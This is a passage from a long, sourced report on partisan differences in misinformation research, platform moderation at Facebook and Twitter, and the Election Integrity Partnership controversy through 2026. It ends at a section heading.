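The study also shows that an outlet's reach can change while its output stays the same. Between June and October 2024, views per tweet among the popular accounts rose about two and a half times for links to right-leaning outlets and stayed level for links to left-leaning ones. Posts by random users showed no such rise. The change may have come from X's ranking of posts or from audiences turning to popular accounts during the campaign, and the data cannot separate the two.

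### How the choice of headlines changes the answer

In most experiments on susceptibility, people judge a mix of true and false headlines. Garrett and Bond found in a survey that conservatives do worse when most of the false items favour the right. Using equal numbers of false headlines for each side removes that effect, but it doesn't reflect the actual news, where more of the falsehoods favour conservatives.

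In *Truth and Bias, Left and Right*, Bernhard Clemm von Hohenberg showed that partisan differences in judging news can depend on which headlines a study uses. A 2019 experiment by Pennycook and Rand had found that Clinton supporters were better than Trump supporters at telling true headlines from false ones. It used 24 headlines, half of them true and half favouring each party. Clemm von Hohenberg randomly drew 16 of the 24, with the same balance, 500 times. Democrats did significantly better in only 49.2% of the draws. With an equally defensible set of headlines, Pennycook and Rand might have reported no difference.

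For his own experiment, Clemm von Hohenberg tried to use a representative sample of news. He collected about 775,000 articles from Google News and 710 items from three fact-checking sites, covering October 2019 to May 2020, and drew 40 political items at random from each collection. Of these 80, 49 were true and 31 false, and the false ones leaned further to the right. He asked 1,393 Americans to each rate the accuracy of eight items on a scale from 0 to 6. He estimated that extreme liberals rated true items 1.13 points higher than false ones, compared with 0.6 points for extreme conservatives. But whether an item suited their politics affected liberals' ratings more than conservatives'.

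Both differences tended to disappear when he balanced the items afterwards. Researchers need a balanced set, with claims equally tempting to both sides, to test whether conservatives are more gullible, but they need a set sampled from the claims people encounter to find out which side ends up with more false beliefs. Even the sampled set depended on which claims three fact-checking organisations chose to examine.

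Pooling many experiments reduces the influence of any one researcher's choices. Sultan, Tump and colleagues combined 256,337 judgements by 11,561 Americans from 31 studies in *Susceptibility to online misinformation* (2024). Like Garrett and Bond, they measured people's ability to tell true from false separately from their general tendency to call things true.

Republicans were worse than Democrats at telling true headlines from false ones. The gap was 0.42 on a scale where guessing scores 0 and the average participant scored 1.19. Republicans were also slightly more inclined to call any headline true, so excessive suspicion does not explain their lower scores. Members of both parties tended to call headlines true when they favored their side, and Sultan and colleagues found no credible difference between the parties in how strong this tendency was. That fits Ditto and colleagues' result,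 although their result comes from a different kind of experiment.

The pooled studies still share some weaknesses. Almost all, like Garrett and Bond's survey, used a far higher proportion of false items than people see online. The false items came mainly from fact-checkers and the true ones mostly from mainstream outlets, so a reader who distrusts the mainstream press may score lower for that reason alone. Clemm von Hohenberg tested whether trust in the media, digital literacy, age or education explained the gap in his data, but none explained much of it. Republicans' judgements improved more than Democrats' when a headline included its source, which suggests that some Republicans know which outlets are reliable.

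The same meta-analysis suggests that sharing false news is not a reliable sign of susceptibility to it. Older people were better than younger people at telling true news from false, although earlier studies found that older people share the most false news. Sultan and colleagues caution that older people who take part in online studies may be unusually comfortable with computers.

*Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled an even larger set of experiments, with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. People everywhere rated true news as more accurate than false news, and they were somewhat better at rejecting false headlines than at accepting true ones. Whether a headline suited their politics had no clear effect on how well they told true from false. They were not especially gullible about headlines that suited them, but they were much more sceptical of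 those that suited the other side, including the true ones. The analysis did not compare left and right, so it cannot explain the gap between American parties, but it suggests that political loyalty may do more to make people reject accurate news than to make them believe false news.

### The politics of the researchers

Researchers choose the topics, the headlines and the definition of misinformation, and few of them are conservatives. *A survey of expert views on misinformation*, published by Sacha Altay and colleagues in 2023, is based on answers from 150 academics who study the subject. The great majority placed themselves left of centre, and none called themselves fairly or very right-wing. They agreed that misinformation covers false and misleading content, but differed on whether intent matters and on which kinds of content to include. Pfänder and Altay report that 53% of these experts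 agreed that people can tell truth from falsehood, while 25% disagreed.

Critics argue that a left-leaning field will miss falsehoods it finds congenial, even if its researchers are honest. Ditto and colleagues suggest that psychology has focused on conservative bias partly because a mostly liberal profession has blind spots, and that people see errors more easily in others than in themselves. A liberal researcher who lists the common political falsehoods of the day may think first of the ones that have annoyed her. If she then tests who believes them, her results will be accurate for that list but misleading as a comparison of the parties. Critics have the same suspicion about the fact-checkers and journalists whose verdicts most studies use, and later researchers tested it with judges from both parties.

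Baron and Jost question whether the research literature has a liberal bias at all. They suspect that psychologists are instead too eager to declare liberals and conservatives equivalent. A liberal researcher who worries about seeming unfair might well overcorrect. Knowing that a field leans left is not enough to tell whether liberal bias or overcorrection is stronger in a given study.

A researcher's politics also do not settle whether a result is correct, but they are a reason to look hard at the steps that involve judgement, which other people can check. Clemm von Hohenberg did so when he redrew the headlines, and he weakened one finding of a Democratic advantage before finding another with a different method. Ditto and colleagues, who had previously published results on both sides of the debate, gathered data from many laboratories whose members were unlikely to share all the same motives.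 A largely liberal profession produced and published their finding of equal bias, which is some evidence that it can reach conclusions its members might not like, though weaker evidence about the questions that nobody thought to ask.

### Whether the harm is large

The partisan gap would matter less if false news did little damage. Ceren Budak, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues argued in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (*Nature*, 2024) that public debate had overstated the problem. Their review found that most people see little false or inflammatory content online, and that exposure is concentrated in a small group who are strongly motivated to look for it. They also thought commentators blamed algorithms too much for this exposure, and social media too much for wider problems such as polarisation. They still wanted companies held responsible for exposure in this small group,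 where the risk of real harm is greatest. They also wanted more research outside the United States and Western Europe, because the harm may be worse elsewhere.

Ullrich Ecker, Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues took the opposite view the same year in a commentary for the same journal, *Misinformation poses a bigger threat to democracy than you might think*, and developed it in a later article, *Why Misinformation Must Not Be Ignored*. They argue that misinformation looks rare only under a narrow definition, and that it affects important beliefs and behaviour.

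The two groups disagree less about the facts than their titles suggest. Even if average exposure to false news is low, it can do serious harm if a small group acts on what it believes, as some of those who stormed the US Capitol in January 2021 did. Budak and colleagues, who are concerned about extreme users, allow for this. Cause and effect are harder to establish, because people who see a lot of false news usually held strong views already.

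Much of the remaining disagreement is about how to define misinformation, which also partly explains the gap between low and high estimates of false news on Twitter in 2016. A broad definition covers more of what could mislead people, including accurate headlines that imply something unsupported. But it also requires someone to decide what is extremely biased or misleading, and their politics can influence that decision more easily than a decision about whether a story is invented.

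## 2016 to 2021: platforms weigh their rules by partisan effect

Facebook's employees also had to decide what counted as misinformation, and their decisions affected what people saw. By the end of 2016 they knew that action against false news would affect conservative pages more, and executives were already judging proposals partly by that effect. Most of the evidence comes from leaked documents and reporters' anonymous interviews with current and former employees. Facebook disputes much of what reporters concluded from it.

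### Trending Topics

Trending Topics was a list of popular news subjects on Facebook that contractors helped to choose. In May 2016 a former contractor told a technology news site that its editors had deliberately kept conservative news off the list. Republican senator John Thune demanded an explanation. According to Reuters' *Facebook Says No Evidence of Political Bias In 'Trending Topics'* (2016), the company's internal inquiry found that editors had approved conservative and liberal topics at nearly identical rates. The inquiry could not substantiate any politically motivated suppression.

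Equal approval rates are limited evidence, because they don't show which stories never came up for approval or whether one side's stories were better sourced. Despite the equal rates, Facebook stopped using a list of ten websites to help pick topics and gave editors more training in avoiding bias. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also met more than a dozen conservative politicians and media figures. The company later dismissed the contractors and let an algorithm choose the topics. The algorithm then promoted a false report that Fox News had fired the presenter Megyn Kelly for supporting Hillary Clinton.

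Gizmodo, which had published the contractor's accusation, reported in November 2016 that the episode had also made executives cautious about false news. One source said Facebook had shelved a News Feed update for identifying hoaxes because it would have disproportionately affected right-wing sites. Gizmodo could not establish whether the update had other faults. Facebook denied withholding any change because of its effect on one party.

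### Measures that hit the right harder

There is better evidence for the months after the election. Facebook staff working on "Project P", for propaganda, soon found dozens of pages that had spread false news before Trump's victory. Nearly all were run from abroad for money, and they leaned clearly to the right. *How conservatives learned to wield power inside Facebook* (2020), a Washington Post investigation reprinted by the Anchorage Daily News, describes a videoconference about the pages in December 2016. Joel Kaplan, a former official in George W. Bush's White House and the company's most senior Republican, objected to removing them all. "We can't remove all of it because it will disproportionately affect conservatives," he said, according to people familiar with the meeting. Facebook quickly removed a few of the worst pages and left most of the others up.

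Facebook then set up "integrity teams" to reduce fake news, spam and clickbait. Horwitz and Seetharaman (2020) report in *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive*, a Wall Street Journal investigation, that these teams found a larger network of accounts and publishers on the American far right than on the far left. Even a measure against headlines such as "You Won't Believe What Happened Next" therefore reduced the reach of conservative material more than liberal material.

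One of the teams' proposals, "Sparing Sharing", targeted hyperactive users. Facebook's ranking software gave a user who reacted to 1,500 posts far more influence than one who reacted to 15, and the most active accounts were much more partisan than average. The proposal would have reduced the spread of posts that these accounts favoured, much as a cap on daily links did in Grinberg and colleagues' Twitter simulation. It would have affected both the far left and the far right, but in the United States it would have affected conservatives more. Carlos Gomez Uribe, who led the team, said the opposite was true in other countries. Zuckerberg approved the change but cut its strength by 80%.

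TheWrap's *Mother Jones Editor-in-Chief Says Facebook's Algorithm Change Decimated Site's Traffic* quotes a later Wall Street Journal report on Facebook's plan in late 2017 to show users less political news. According to the report, policy executives worried about the plan's effect on right-wing sites such as the Daily Wire, so engineers redesigned it to affect left-leaning sites such as Mother Jones more than first planned. Facebook told Salon (2020) that it had made no changes "with the intent of impacting individual publishers".

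Conservative publishers still lost readers. Facebook had a second tool, "Informed Engagement", which limited posts that people tended to share without reading the article. According to the Washington Times (2021), internal estimates suggested that switching off both this tool and Sparing Sharing would raise the newspaper's own traffic by 18% and Breitbart's by 20%. In 2019 Facebook dropped Informed Engagement and kept Sparing Sharing. One researcher had warned of a backlash if outsiders learned that the company had "experimented" at conservative publishers' expense.

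Political pressure also affected penalties for individual pages. Two false posts within 90 days made a page a "repeat offender", which could reduce its reach and block its advertising. A 2020 NBC News report carried by NBC Bay Area said that Facebook had spared several conservative pages this penalty. *Political Influences on Content Policy*, a memo that a departing employee posted inside the company in December 2020, said that the public policy team had challenged a number of these designations early that year. The team, which handled relations with governments, made most of the challenges on behalf of large conservative publishers, including Breitbart and PragerU, and none for liberal ones.

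Conservative publishers may have had more penalties to appeal, which would explain some of this imbalance. But one challenge described the publisher as "extremely sensitive" and willing to complain publicly of bias, which suggests that fear of a public dispute also mattered.

### The argument inside Facebook

Kaplan argued that conservatives did not regard the Project P pages as fake news, so Facebook needed guidelines it could defend to them before it acted. He also worried about the effect on publishers who simply had enthusiastic followers. Lindsey Shepard, a former marketing director who helped set up the process for vetting such changes, told Horwitz and Seetharaman that the process arose from reasonable concern that engineers might let their politics influence the platform. Facebook's employees had given $5,171 to Trump's 2016 campaign and $1.1 million to committees supporting Clinton.

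The other camp thought a rule against false news should apply to the behaviour, whichever party it came from. Critics also objected to making one department responsible for both content rules and keeping politicians happy. The December 2020 memo proposed a firewall between the two, like the one between a newspaper's editors and its business staff. A colleague replied that the memo's author was too quick to assume that fact-checkers had no political motives, and that the company was already removing too much speech.

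One case in the memo gives some support to both of them. An anti-abortion group claimed that abortion is never medically necessary, and in 2019 a fact-checker rated the claim false. Republican senators complained, and Facebook exempted the post from fact-checking. The international body that oversees fact-checkers later upheld the rating but said the fact-checker should have disclosed its authors' links to advocacy groups.

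The two camps eventually defined fairness differently for the company's software. According to MIT Technology Review's *He got Facebook hooked on AI* (2021), Facebook's Responsible AI team wrote that a fair misinformation detector should flag more posts from whichever group, conservatives or liberals, posts more misinformation. Members of Kaplan's team held that a detector should not affect conservatives more than liberals, and stopped the release of models that did.

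Suppose each side publishes 1,000 posts, and 100 of the right's posts and 40 of the left's are false. A detector that catches 80% of false posts and flags no accurate ones will flag 80 conservative posts and 32 liberal ones. It passes the Responsible AI team's test but fails the other, which requires equal numbers. To equalise them, engineers must either let another 48 false conservative posts through or flag 48 accurate liberal ones. A former researcher told MIT Technology Review that Kaplan's team had blocked, on these grounds, software for detecting false medical claims, although it had clearly cut the audience of anti-vaccine campaigns. The changes the team asked for would have left it with no effect on the problem.

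Detectors make errors, and one that wrongly flagged accurate conservative posts would also have a lopsided effect, so Kaplan's team was right to investigate. To find the cause, engineers would need to compare error rates for each side, which requires agreement on which posts are false. The Responsible AI team's guidance relied on "public consensus" for this, but there was no consensus on many political claims.

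Facebook denied that these cases formed a pattern. Guy Rosen, its vice-president for integrity, replied in *Investments to Fight Polarization* (2020) that the Journal's reporters had picked out a couple of rejected projects and ignored dozens of changes the company had made. In *Facebook Killed News Feed Fixes Over Fear of Conservative Backlash*, Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin found no sign in the leaked papers to support the opposite accusation, that Facebook planned to censor conservatives.

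### Congress and the executive order

Republicans in Congress knew little of these debates but saw the results of moderation. When Zuckerberg testified in April 2018, Senator Ted Cruz accused Facebook of "a pervasive pattern of political bias". He cited Diamond and Silk, two pro-Trump commentators whom Facebook had warned about "unsafe" content. Zuckerberg called the warning an enforcement error. The company then commissioned an audit from Jon Kyl, a former Republican senator, whose interim report in August 2019 listed many complaints but did not analyse enforcement data. Facebook nonetheless agreed to hire staff to work with conservative groups and to relax a rule on medical images that had blocked some anti-abortion advertisements.

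On 26 May 2020, the day the Journal published its account of Facebook's debates, Twitter attached a fact-checking link to two of Trump's posts about postal voting. Two days later Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Online Censorship", aimed at Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. That law protects platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post and over moderation done in good faith. The order required the Commerce Department to ask the Federal Communications Commission for rules narrowing that protection, and required federal agencies to review their spending on online advertising. The commission never adopted such rules, and President Joe Biden revoked the order in May 2021.

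### Two replies to the charge of bias

*False Accusation* (Barrett and Sims, 2021), a report from New York University's Stern business school, reviewed the available data and individual cases and concluded that the charge that platforms censor conservatives was unfounded. Barrett and Sims argued that platforms amplify conservative voices, as Guynn (2021) reported in USA Today. Engagement figures were common evidence for this view. Nieman Lab's *Two new studies show, again, that Facebook doesn't censor conservatives* (2020) cites a finding that right-leaning pages consistently earned more interactions than other pages.

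Popularity cannot settle whether platforms were biased, because a popular page can still reach fewer people than it would without a platform's intervention. If Facebook's estimates were right, this happened to Breitbart. More broadly, the law professor Jonathan Turley (2021) pointed out in *The NYU Study* that the report itself acknowledged a lack of hard data, which in his view left the question open. Barrett and Sims had good grounds for saying that nobody had proved systematic bias, but they went too far in calling the accusation "disinformation", since many of the people who made it sincerely believed it.

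Since 2016, Twitter had kept a randomly chosen 1% of its users on a chronological feed, while most others received a feed ranked by algorithm. *Algorithmic amplification of politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, 2022) used this experiment to measure how far the algorithm spread posts by elected politicians in seven countries between April and August 2020. It defined amplification as the extra proportion of users a post reached in ranked feeds. A post with 0% amplification reaches the same proportion of users in both groups, and a post with 100% reaches twice as large a proportion in the ranked group.

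In six of the seven countries, the algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. In Canada, amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. The researchers also examined 6.2 million political news articles shared on Twitter in the United States and found that the algorithm generally favoured right-leaning outlets. They could not say why, but the algorithm may have responded to how users reacted to posts without being designed to favour either side.

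Random assignment makes this strong evidence that Twitter's ranking did not suppress conservatives in general. It is weak evidence about enforcement, because posts that Twitter removed were missing from both kinds of feed. Twitter could have amplified conservative politicians and also suspended conservative users unfairly.

### Three disputed decisions

On 14 October 2020, three weeks before the election, the *New York Post* published a story based on emails from a laptop that had belonged to Hunter Biden, the Democratic candidate's son. Twitter blocked links to it under a rule against hacked material and locked the newspaper out of its account. Facebook reduced the story's distribution while it waited for fact-checkers. Neither company had established that the story was false, so a partisan gap in misinformation cannot justify what they did.

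Twitter changed its rule within two days, though the *Post* did not regain its account until the end of the month. Jack Dorsey, Twitter's chief executive, told Congress in March 2021 that the decision had been a mistake. Zuckerberg wrote to the House Judiciary Committee in August 2024 that the reporting was not Russian disinformation and that Facebook should not have demoted it.

In the second case, Facebook treated an unresolved question as settled. In February 2021 it added the claim that Covid-19 was "man-made or manufactured" to the list of falsehoods it would remove. This claim is narrower than the theory that the virus came from a laboratory, since a natural virus could also have escaped from one, but critics commonly describe the rule as a ban on that theory. Facebook withdrew the rule on 26 May 2021, citing continuing investigations into the virus's origin. Zuckerberg said in a 2023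 interview that the scientific establishment had asked for censorship of claims that later proved debatable or true.

The companies conceded least when they suspended Trump. Facebook suspended him indefinitely after his supporters stormed the Capitol on 6 January 2021. Two days after the riot, Twitter banned him permanently, citing the risk of further incitement to violence. The platforms had already spent weeks labelling his claims of election fraud, which the Election Integrity Partnership, a university-led research consortium, was also tracking. Dorsey said the ban was right in the circumstances but set a dangerous precedent. Elon Musk restored the account in November 2022, after buying Twitter.

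Facebook referred its decision to the Oversight Board, a body it had created to review its moderation. In May 2021 the board upheld the initial suspension but criticised Facebook for imposing an indefinite penalty that its rules did not provide for. Facebook changed the penalty to a two-year suspension and let Trump return in early 2023. In January 2025 its parent company, Meta, announced the end of its American fact-checking programme and agreed to pay $25 million to settle Trump's lawsuit over the suspension, without admitting wrongdoing.

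## 2020 to 2022: the Election Integrity Partnership

The Election Integrity Partnership (EIP) was a consortium of researchers who looked for false and misleading claims about voting during the 2020 election and reported some of them to social media companies. Critics came to see it as a means for the federal government to censor conservatives. Its founders say they did research and passed on tips, which the companies were free to ignore. A House committee later published many of the EIP's internal records, so the dispute is largely about how to interpret the same documents.

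### Founders, purpose and scope

The Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied abuse of the internet, ran the EIP with the University of Washington's Center for an Informed Public, the social media analysis company Graphika, and the Digital Forensic Research Lab at the Atlantic Council, a think tank. Alex Stamos, Facebook's chief security officer until 2018, directed the Observatory, and Renée DiResta managed its research. About 120 analysts took part, many of them Stanford students.

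According to *The Long Fuse* (2021), the Election Integrity Partnership's final report, the idea for the consortium came from four students who had been volunteer interns at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). More than 10,000 local jurisdictions run American elections, and no federal agency was responsible for answering false claims about them. CISA helped protect election systems from hackers, the FBI dealt with crimes, and the intelligence agencies dealt with foreign governments. A county official who saw a false rumour spreading had nowhere to send it, especially if Americans had started it.

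This gap exists partly because the First Amendment protects most false political speech from government action. The partnership's founders thought that a private group could do work that an agency could not. Critics object that an agency barred from policing speech should not help set up a private body that does it.

The EIP limited itself to four kinds of content. "Procedural interference" was false information about how or when to vote, and "participation interference" was content that deterred people from voting, such as false reports of long queues. "Fraud" was encouragement to vote illegally. "Delegitimization of election results" included accusations of wrongdoing with "inaccurate or missing evidence", so it covered unproven claims as well as claims known to be false. The EIP excluded comments about candidates' character or actions.

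### From a tip to a platform's decision

Stamos gave an example of the process in the House Judiciary Committee's *Interview of Alexander Stamos* (2023). In October 2020 a member of Kentucky's State Board of Elections found a fake Facebook page in the board's name that asked citizens to report ballot irregularities. The official emailed a clearing house that the non-profit Center for Internet Security runs for election officials. The clearing house's staff opened a ticket in the EIP's tracking software.

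The EIP's own analysts, rather than officials, created 79% of the tickets. Each analyst watched a particular state or community. The Center for Internet Security created 16%, and the rest came from groups such as the civil rights organisation NAACP, the Democratic National Committee and the State Department's Global Engagement Center. The EIP also invited the Republican National Committee to send reports, but Stamos said the committee did not reply.

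A Stanford student took the Kentucky ticket, found a related website and Twitter account, and saved copies of both. The website's registration details matched those of a marketing firm's owner who had supported a Democratic Senate candidate. That candidate had lost the primary and, without evidence, blamed postal voting.

On other tickets, the first analyst usually looked for a fact-check or a statement from an election official, then rated the ticket's urgency by how much harm the content could do and how far it had spread. Senior analysts traced the claim's origin and looked for signs of foreign involvement. A manager then decided whether to keep watching, publish something, close the ticket or alert a platform.

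The EIP alerted a platform by "tagging" it, which let the company's representative see the ticket. Analysts were supposed to do this only when a post appeared to break the platform's published rules. In the Kentucky case, the platforms removed the accounts for impersonation, and the EIP sent its findings back to the clearing house for the state board.

The EIP also handled less clear cases, including mistaken claims posted without intent to deceive. On 13 October 2020, a civil society group reported a Facebook post with advice about marks on ballots. The advice was well meant but wrong for some states, and people were copying it from one site to another. The EIP tagged Facebook and Twitter so that they could judge the post by their own rules, and it told the election officials' clearing house that the claim might spread to other places.

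### What the EIP counted

Between 3 September and 19 November 2020, the EIP processed 639 tickets that fell within its scope. It opened 240 tickets from 2 to 4 November. It tagged at least one outside organisation on 363 tickets, including Twitter on 220 and Facebook on 158. Twitter responded to 84% of the tickets it was tagged on and Facebook to 76%, though a response meant only that the company was looking into the matter.

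A ticket could contain one link or hundreds. On 7 December 2020 the researchers used software to visit all 4,832 links from the tickets and record what a user in the United States would see. Platforms had taken visible action on 35% of them, or about 1,700. They had labelled 21% and put 1% behind a warning that users had to click past. Another 13% were no longer available.

The 35% is an imperfect measure of moderation. The software could not distinguish posts deleted by platforms from posts deleted by users, so it may have counted some users' deletions as enforcement. It also could not detect demotion, so platforms may have limited the reach of some of the other 65%. And the platforms might have acted on many of the posts in the 35% without the EIP's help.

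To study who spread the claims, the researchers examined the 153 incidents that had spread widely on Twitter or that analysts had marked as high priority. They grouped influential accounts into left and right according to who retweeted them. Right-leaning accounts received more retweets than left-leaning ones in 129 incidents and fewer in 23. Across all the incidents, right-leaning accounts received 17.8 million retweets for their posts about them, and left-leaning accounts received 1.9 million. Many posts from left-leaning accounts were attempts to correct the claims, so the retweet totals understate the difference in support for false claims.

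The researchers also listed 21 "repeat spreaders", accounts with heavily retweeted posts in at least ten incidents. All were on the right, including Donald Trump, two of his sons, the Fox News host Sean Hannity and Breitbart. The actor James Woods came first, with 27 incidents. A similar list of twelve Facebook pages included three left-leaning ones, mainly because they had tried to correct false claims.

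Left-leaning users spread some misleading stories too. The Election Integrity Partnership's *Repeat Offenders* (2020), published before the election, followed a local television report about mail dumped in a car park in Glendale, California. The story spread first among left-leaning users, who treated it as proof that voters could not trust the Postal Service under Trump. Five days after the original report, the conservative activist Tom Fitton also used it as evidence against postal voting, arguing that people should vote in person.

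These counts depend on what the analysts looked for. The analysts prioritized swing states and found more on platforms that were easy to search, and the final report acknowledges that the tickets reflect the biases of the people who could create them. Their choices also determined which incidents could produce repeat spreaders. A different selection might well have put a few left-leaning accounts on the list, but only a very different one could have reversed a ratio of 129 to 23.

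### Why the tickets fell mostly on one side

Of the 639 tickets, 72% were about claims that cast doubt on the election's results. Trump had said since the spring that postal voting would lead to fraud, and experts expected more Democrats than Republicans to vote by post. After he lost, he refused to accept the result and said the election was stolen. A losing candidate's supporters have more reason than the winner's to make that claim.

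Platforms acted on about 45% of links to premature claims of victory, a higher share than in any other category. Trump declared victory on election night while officials were still counting votes, and Joe Biden did not. A neutrally worded rule against declaring victory early therefore applied mostly to one side.

A project that covered false claims about the candidates' policies or private lives would have found a different partisan mix. Even within the EIP's scope, the mix depended on events. If Trump had narrowly won, the stories about mail dumped by his Postal Service might have grown into a larger movement on the left. When the researchers worked with Twitter on the 2022 midterms, they examined six networks of fake accounts promoting Iranian and Chinese interests. Stamos said these accounts generally pushed progressive ideas and attacked Republicans.

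The EIP's scope was still a choice, and its founders could have foreseen much of the imbalance. They chose the scope in the summer of 2020, after Twitter had attached a fact-checking link to Trump's posts about postal voting. DiResta (2022), in *Written Testimony of Renée DiResta*, told Congress that the founders had planned for a repeat of Russia's 2016 interference but found that most of the viral false claims came from Americans. Fewer than 1% of the tickets involved any foreign interference. False claims about how to vote and who won are an obvious subject for a project on election integrity, but people who distrusted the researchers had reason to notice which party it would affect.

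### The House report and CISA's role

In November 2023 the House Judiciary Committee's Republican staff published *The Weaponization of "Disinformation" Pseudo-Experts and Bureaucrats*, a 104-page report that accused the EIP of taking part in federal censorship. The committee, led by Republican Jim Jordan, also released records it had subpoenaed from Stanford, including tickets. Stamos was interviewed five months before the report, so he was answering earlier versions of the accusations. DiResta's July 2022 testimony described the EIP's work and did not respond to any charge of censorship.

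The staff argued that CISA was behind the EIP. Their best evidence was a July 2020 email in which Graham Brookie, who directed the Atlantic Council's lab, wrote that the partners had set up the EIP "at the request of DHS/CISA" (DHS is the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department). According to the EIP, the students took the idea to Stanford, Stanford presented it to CISA on 9 July, and the partners formed the group after consulting the agency. Both accounts could be true if CISA's staff encouraged an idea that came from the students.

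The two sides also disagree about how closely the EIP and the government worked together. Stamos told the House Judiciary Committee that the project received no public funding and that no agency had special access to its internal research systems, though some University of Washington researchers received part of their support from federal science grants. *The Long Fuse* reproduces a ticket on which "government partners" had commented, so some officials or their representatives could at least read and answer the tickets that the EIP shared with them. The clearing house that forwarded election officials' reports received funding from CISA, and a CISA team helped with the reporting.

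These facts show that CISA was involved in the EIP's work, but not that it chose which posts the EIP investigated or told platforms to remove them. Most tickets came from the EIP's own analysts, and most of the tickets from the clearing house originated with state and local election officials.

### Whether the EIP asked for removals

Stamos said that the EIP never censored anyone, because it could not remove or label a post. He said that when content clearly broke a platform's rules, the EIP "could refer it to the companies so they could make their own determinations". DiResta had also told Congress that the companies made their own decisions.

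The committee's staff published comments in which EIP analysts recommended that platforms remove or label particular posts, and in one case repeated a recommendation to suspend an account for the duration of election day. Recommending removal amounts to asking for it, so Stamos's description is accurate about who decided but leaves out part of what the EIP did. The platforms took no visible action on 65% of the links, which is good evidence that they did not treat the EIP's reports as orders.

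Private researchers are exercising free speech when they ask a company to delete a post, but government officials who pressure a company to do so, a practice known as jawboning, may be breaking the law. The committee's accusation therefore depends on whether the EIP was acting for the government, which the plaintiffs in later lawsuits tried to prove.

### True statements and jokes

The committee's staff wrote that the EIP had flagged true information, jokes and political opinions, mostly from conservatives. One of their examples was a joke by Mike Huckabee, a former Republican governor, about filling in postal ballots for his dead relatives. Taken literally, the joke fits the EIP's category of content that encourages people to vote illegally. Few readers would have taken it that way, but the same words copied without his name might have looked like a confession.

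Stamos said that many of the EIP's referrals were about the time, place or manner of voting, or about accounts that impersonated election officials. He added that Stanford's team had flagged false statements that could help candidates of either party. His account is compatible with the staff's examples, because the EIP could have handled many clear cases and some doubtful ones.

The EIP's own figures show that it investigated posts containing true statements. Analysts found that 49% of tickets involved an exaggerated issue, 18% featured material taken out of its original time or place, and 17% involved claims that nobody could verify, such as a story about a friend of a friend. The EIP could therefore open a ticket on real photographs of discarded mail if someone presented them as proof of organised fraud.

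Analysts found an outside fact-check for only 42% of the tickets. The others concerned claims that had attracted little attention, claims that were hard to disprove, or threats of violence, which are not factual claims. Tickets about only left-leaning accounts were as likely to include a fact-check as tickets about only right-leaning ones. This suggests that analysts did not accept weaker evidence against one side, although it does not show whether the fact-checkers were fair.

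The question of true statements became harder in the researchers' next project. After drug companies announced Covid-19 vaccines in late 2020, Stanford and its partners added new organisations and created the Virality Project to study popular rumours about vaccine safety and effectiveness. Its main products were public weekly reports meant to help health officials respond. Stamos said that because scientists were still working out the facts, the project's goal was not to identify misinformation.

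The journalist Matt Taibbi, who had access to Twitter's internal files, published part of an email from the project that mentioned "true vaccine side effects" and true posts that could make people hesitate to get vaccinated. He said the project had recommended action against such content. Stamos replied that the words came from a question students had asked several companies about what kinds of vaccine stories they wanted to hear about.

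If Stamos is right, the email did not ask companies to remove true posts, but it does suggest that the students were prepared to tell companies about accurate posts if the companies wanted to know. Like the *Chicago Tribune*'s headline about the doctor's death, a true account of a side effect can mislead readers, but it can also be information people need when deciding about a vaccine.

### The figure of 22 million tweets

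Critics have often said that the EIP censored 22 million tweets. Michael Shellenberger, another writer with access to Twitter's files, told Congress in March 2023 that the EIP had put misinformation labels on that many. The EIP could not label tweets, and 22 million is not the number of tweets it reported to anyone.

The researchers calculated the number after the election to measure how far rumours had spread. They had collected 859 million tweets containing election-related terms, and they searched these for posts about the 153 incidents. They found 21,897,364, in three groups:

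| How the researchers found the tweets | Number |
|---|---|
| Tweets recorded in a ticket, with their retweets, quotes and replies | 5,888,771 |
| Other tweets with a link recorded in a ticket | 1,094,115 |
| Other tweets that matched a keyword search | 14,914,478 |

More than two thirds of the total therefore came from keyword searches. The total included tweets from people arguing against a rumour as well as from people who believed it. The false claim that Dominion voting machines had switched votes from Trump to Biden accounted for almost 7.2 million tweets.

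The 4,832 links in the EIP's tickets, which covered Twitter and several other platforms, are a better measure of what it passed to platforms than the count of 22 million tweets. The number of links may still understate the EIP's influence. Its lists usually gave a few examples of a claim, so a company that agreed with a report could find other copies, and removing a popular tweet also removes its retweets. But the 22 million figure is not a count of censored tweets, because it includes every tweet the researchers could find about the rumours, whatever Twitter did with it.

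### The "GEC Files"

A similar confusion returned in 2026. On 21 August Sarah Rogers, the State Department's under secretary for public diplomacy, published documents on X that she called the "GEC Files", after the Global Engagement Center, a since-closed State Department office that countered foreign propaganda. Rogers argued that because the GEC could not itself act against Americans' political speech, it used the EIP to get platforms to remove that speech.

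In *The "GEC Files" Don't Show a Censorship Operation*, DiResta (2026) replied that Jordan's committee had already released the GEC's 15 tickets in 2023. She counted 13 that named a foreign state outlet or proxy, such as Russia's RT and Sputnik. The EIP raised the content of nine of the 15 with technology companies. She wrote that none of the tickets contained a government request to censor anything. DiResta was one of the EIP's leaders and has defended it for years, but readers can check her count against the published tickets.

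Much of Rogers's case rested on one ticket from just before the election. It concerned leaked videos of calls run by the Sunrise Movement, a left-wing environmental group. Edited clips had spread widely as supposed proof that activists and federal employees were planning a coup. The GEC analyst said the clips had turned up during a search for foreign efforts to promote stories about election violence. Because Americans might be involved, the analyst wrote, "I am unable to investigate the tweets or videos further." Three days later, the analyst reported that Sputnik was spreading the story.

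Rogers saw the ticket as a serious breach of the GEC's foreign mandate. DiResta answered that lawyers in Trump's own State Department had approved the GEC's work with the EIP. The analyst's note gives some support to both. It shows an official who knew the limits of the job and stopped there, but who also passed material about Americans to a group without those limits. The ticket shows that this could happen, but a single ticket is too little evidence that it was the purpose of the arrangement.

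Rogers also wrote that the EIP had "tracked nearly half a million Tweets" about the videos. The exact figure, 475,581, comes from the same post-election count as the 22 million figure. As DiResta points out, the GEC did not send those tweets to the EIP, and the EIP did not send them to Twitter.

The two sides also disagree about how large a part the GEC played. Jordan's committee called it one of the organisations the EIP tagged most often. DiResta replied that the EIP had tagged it on only 2.5% of tickets. Both statements refer to the same chart in *The Long Fuse*, which ranks the GEC seventh of 13 organisations.

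## 2022 to 2026: investigations, lawsuits and funding cuts

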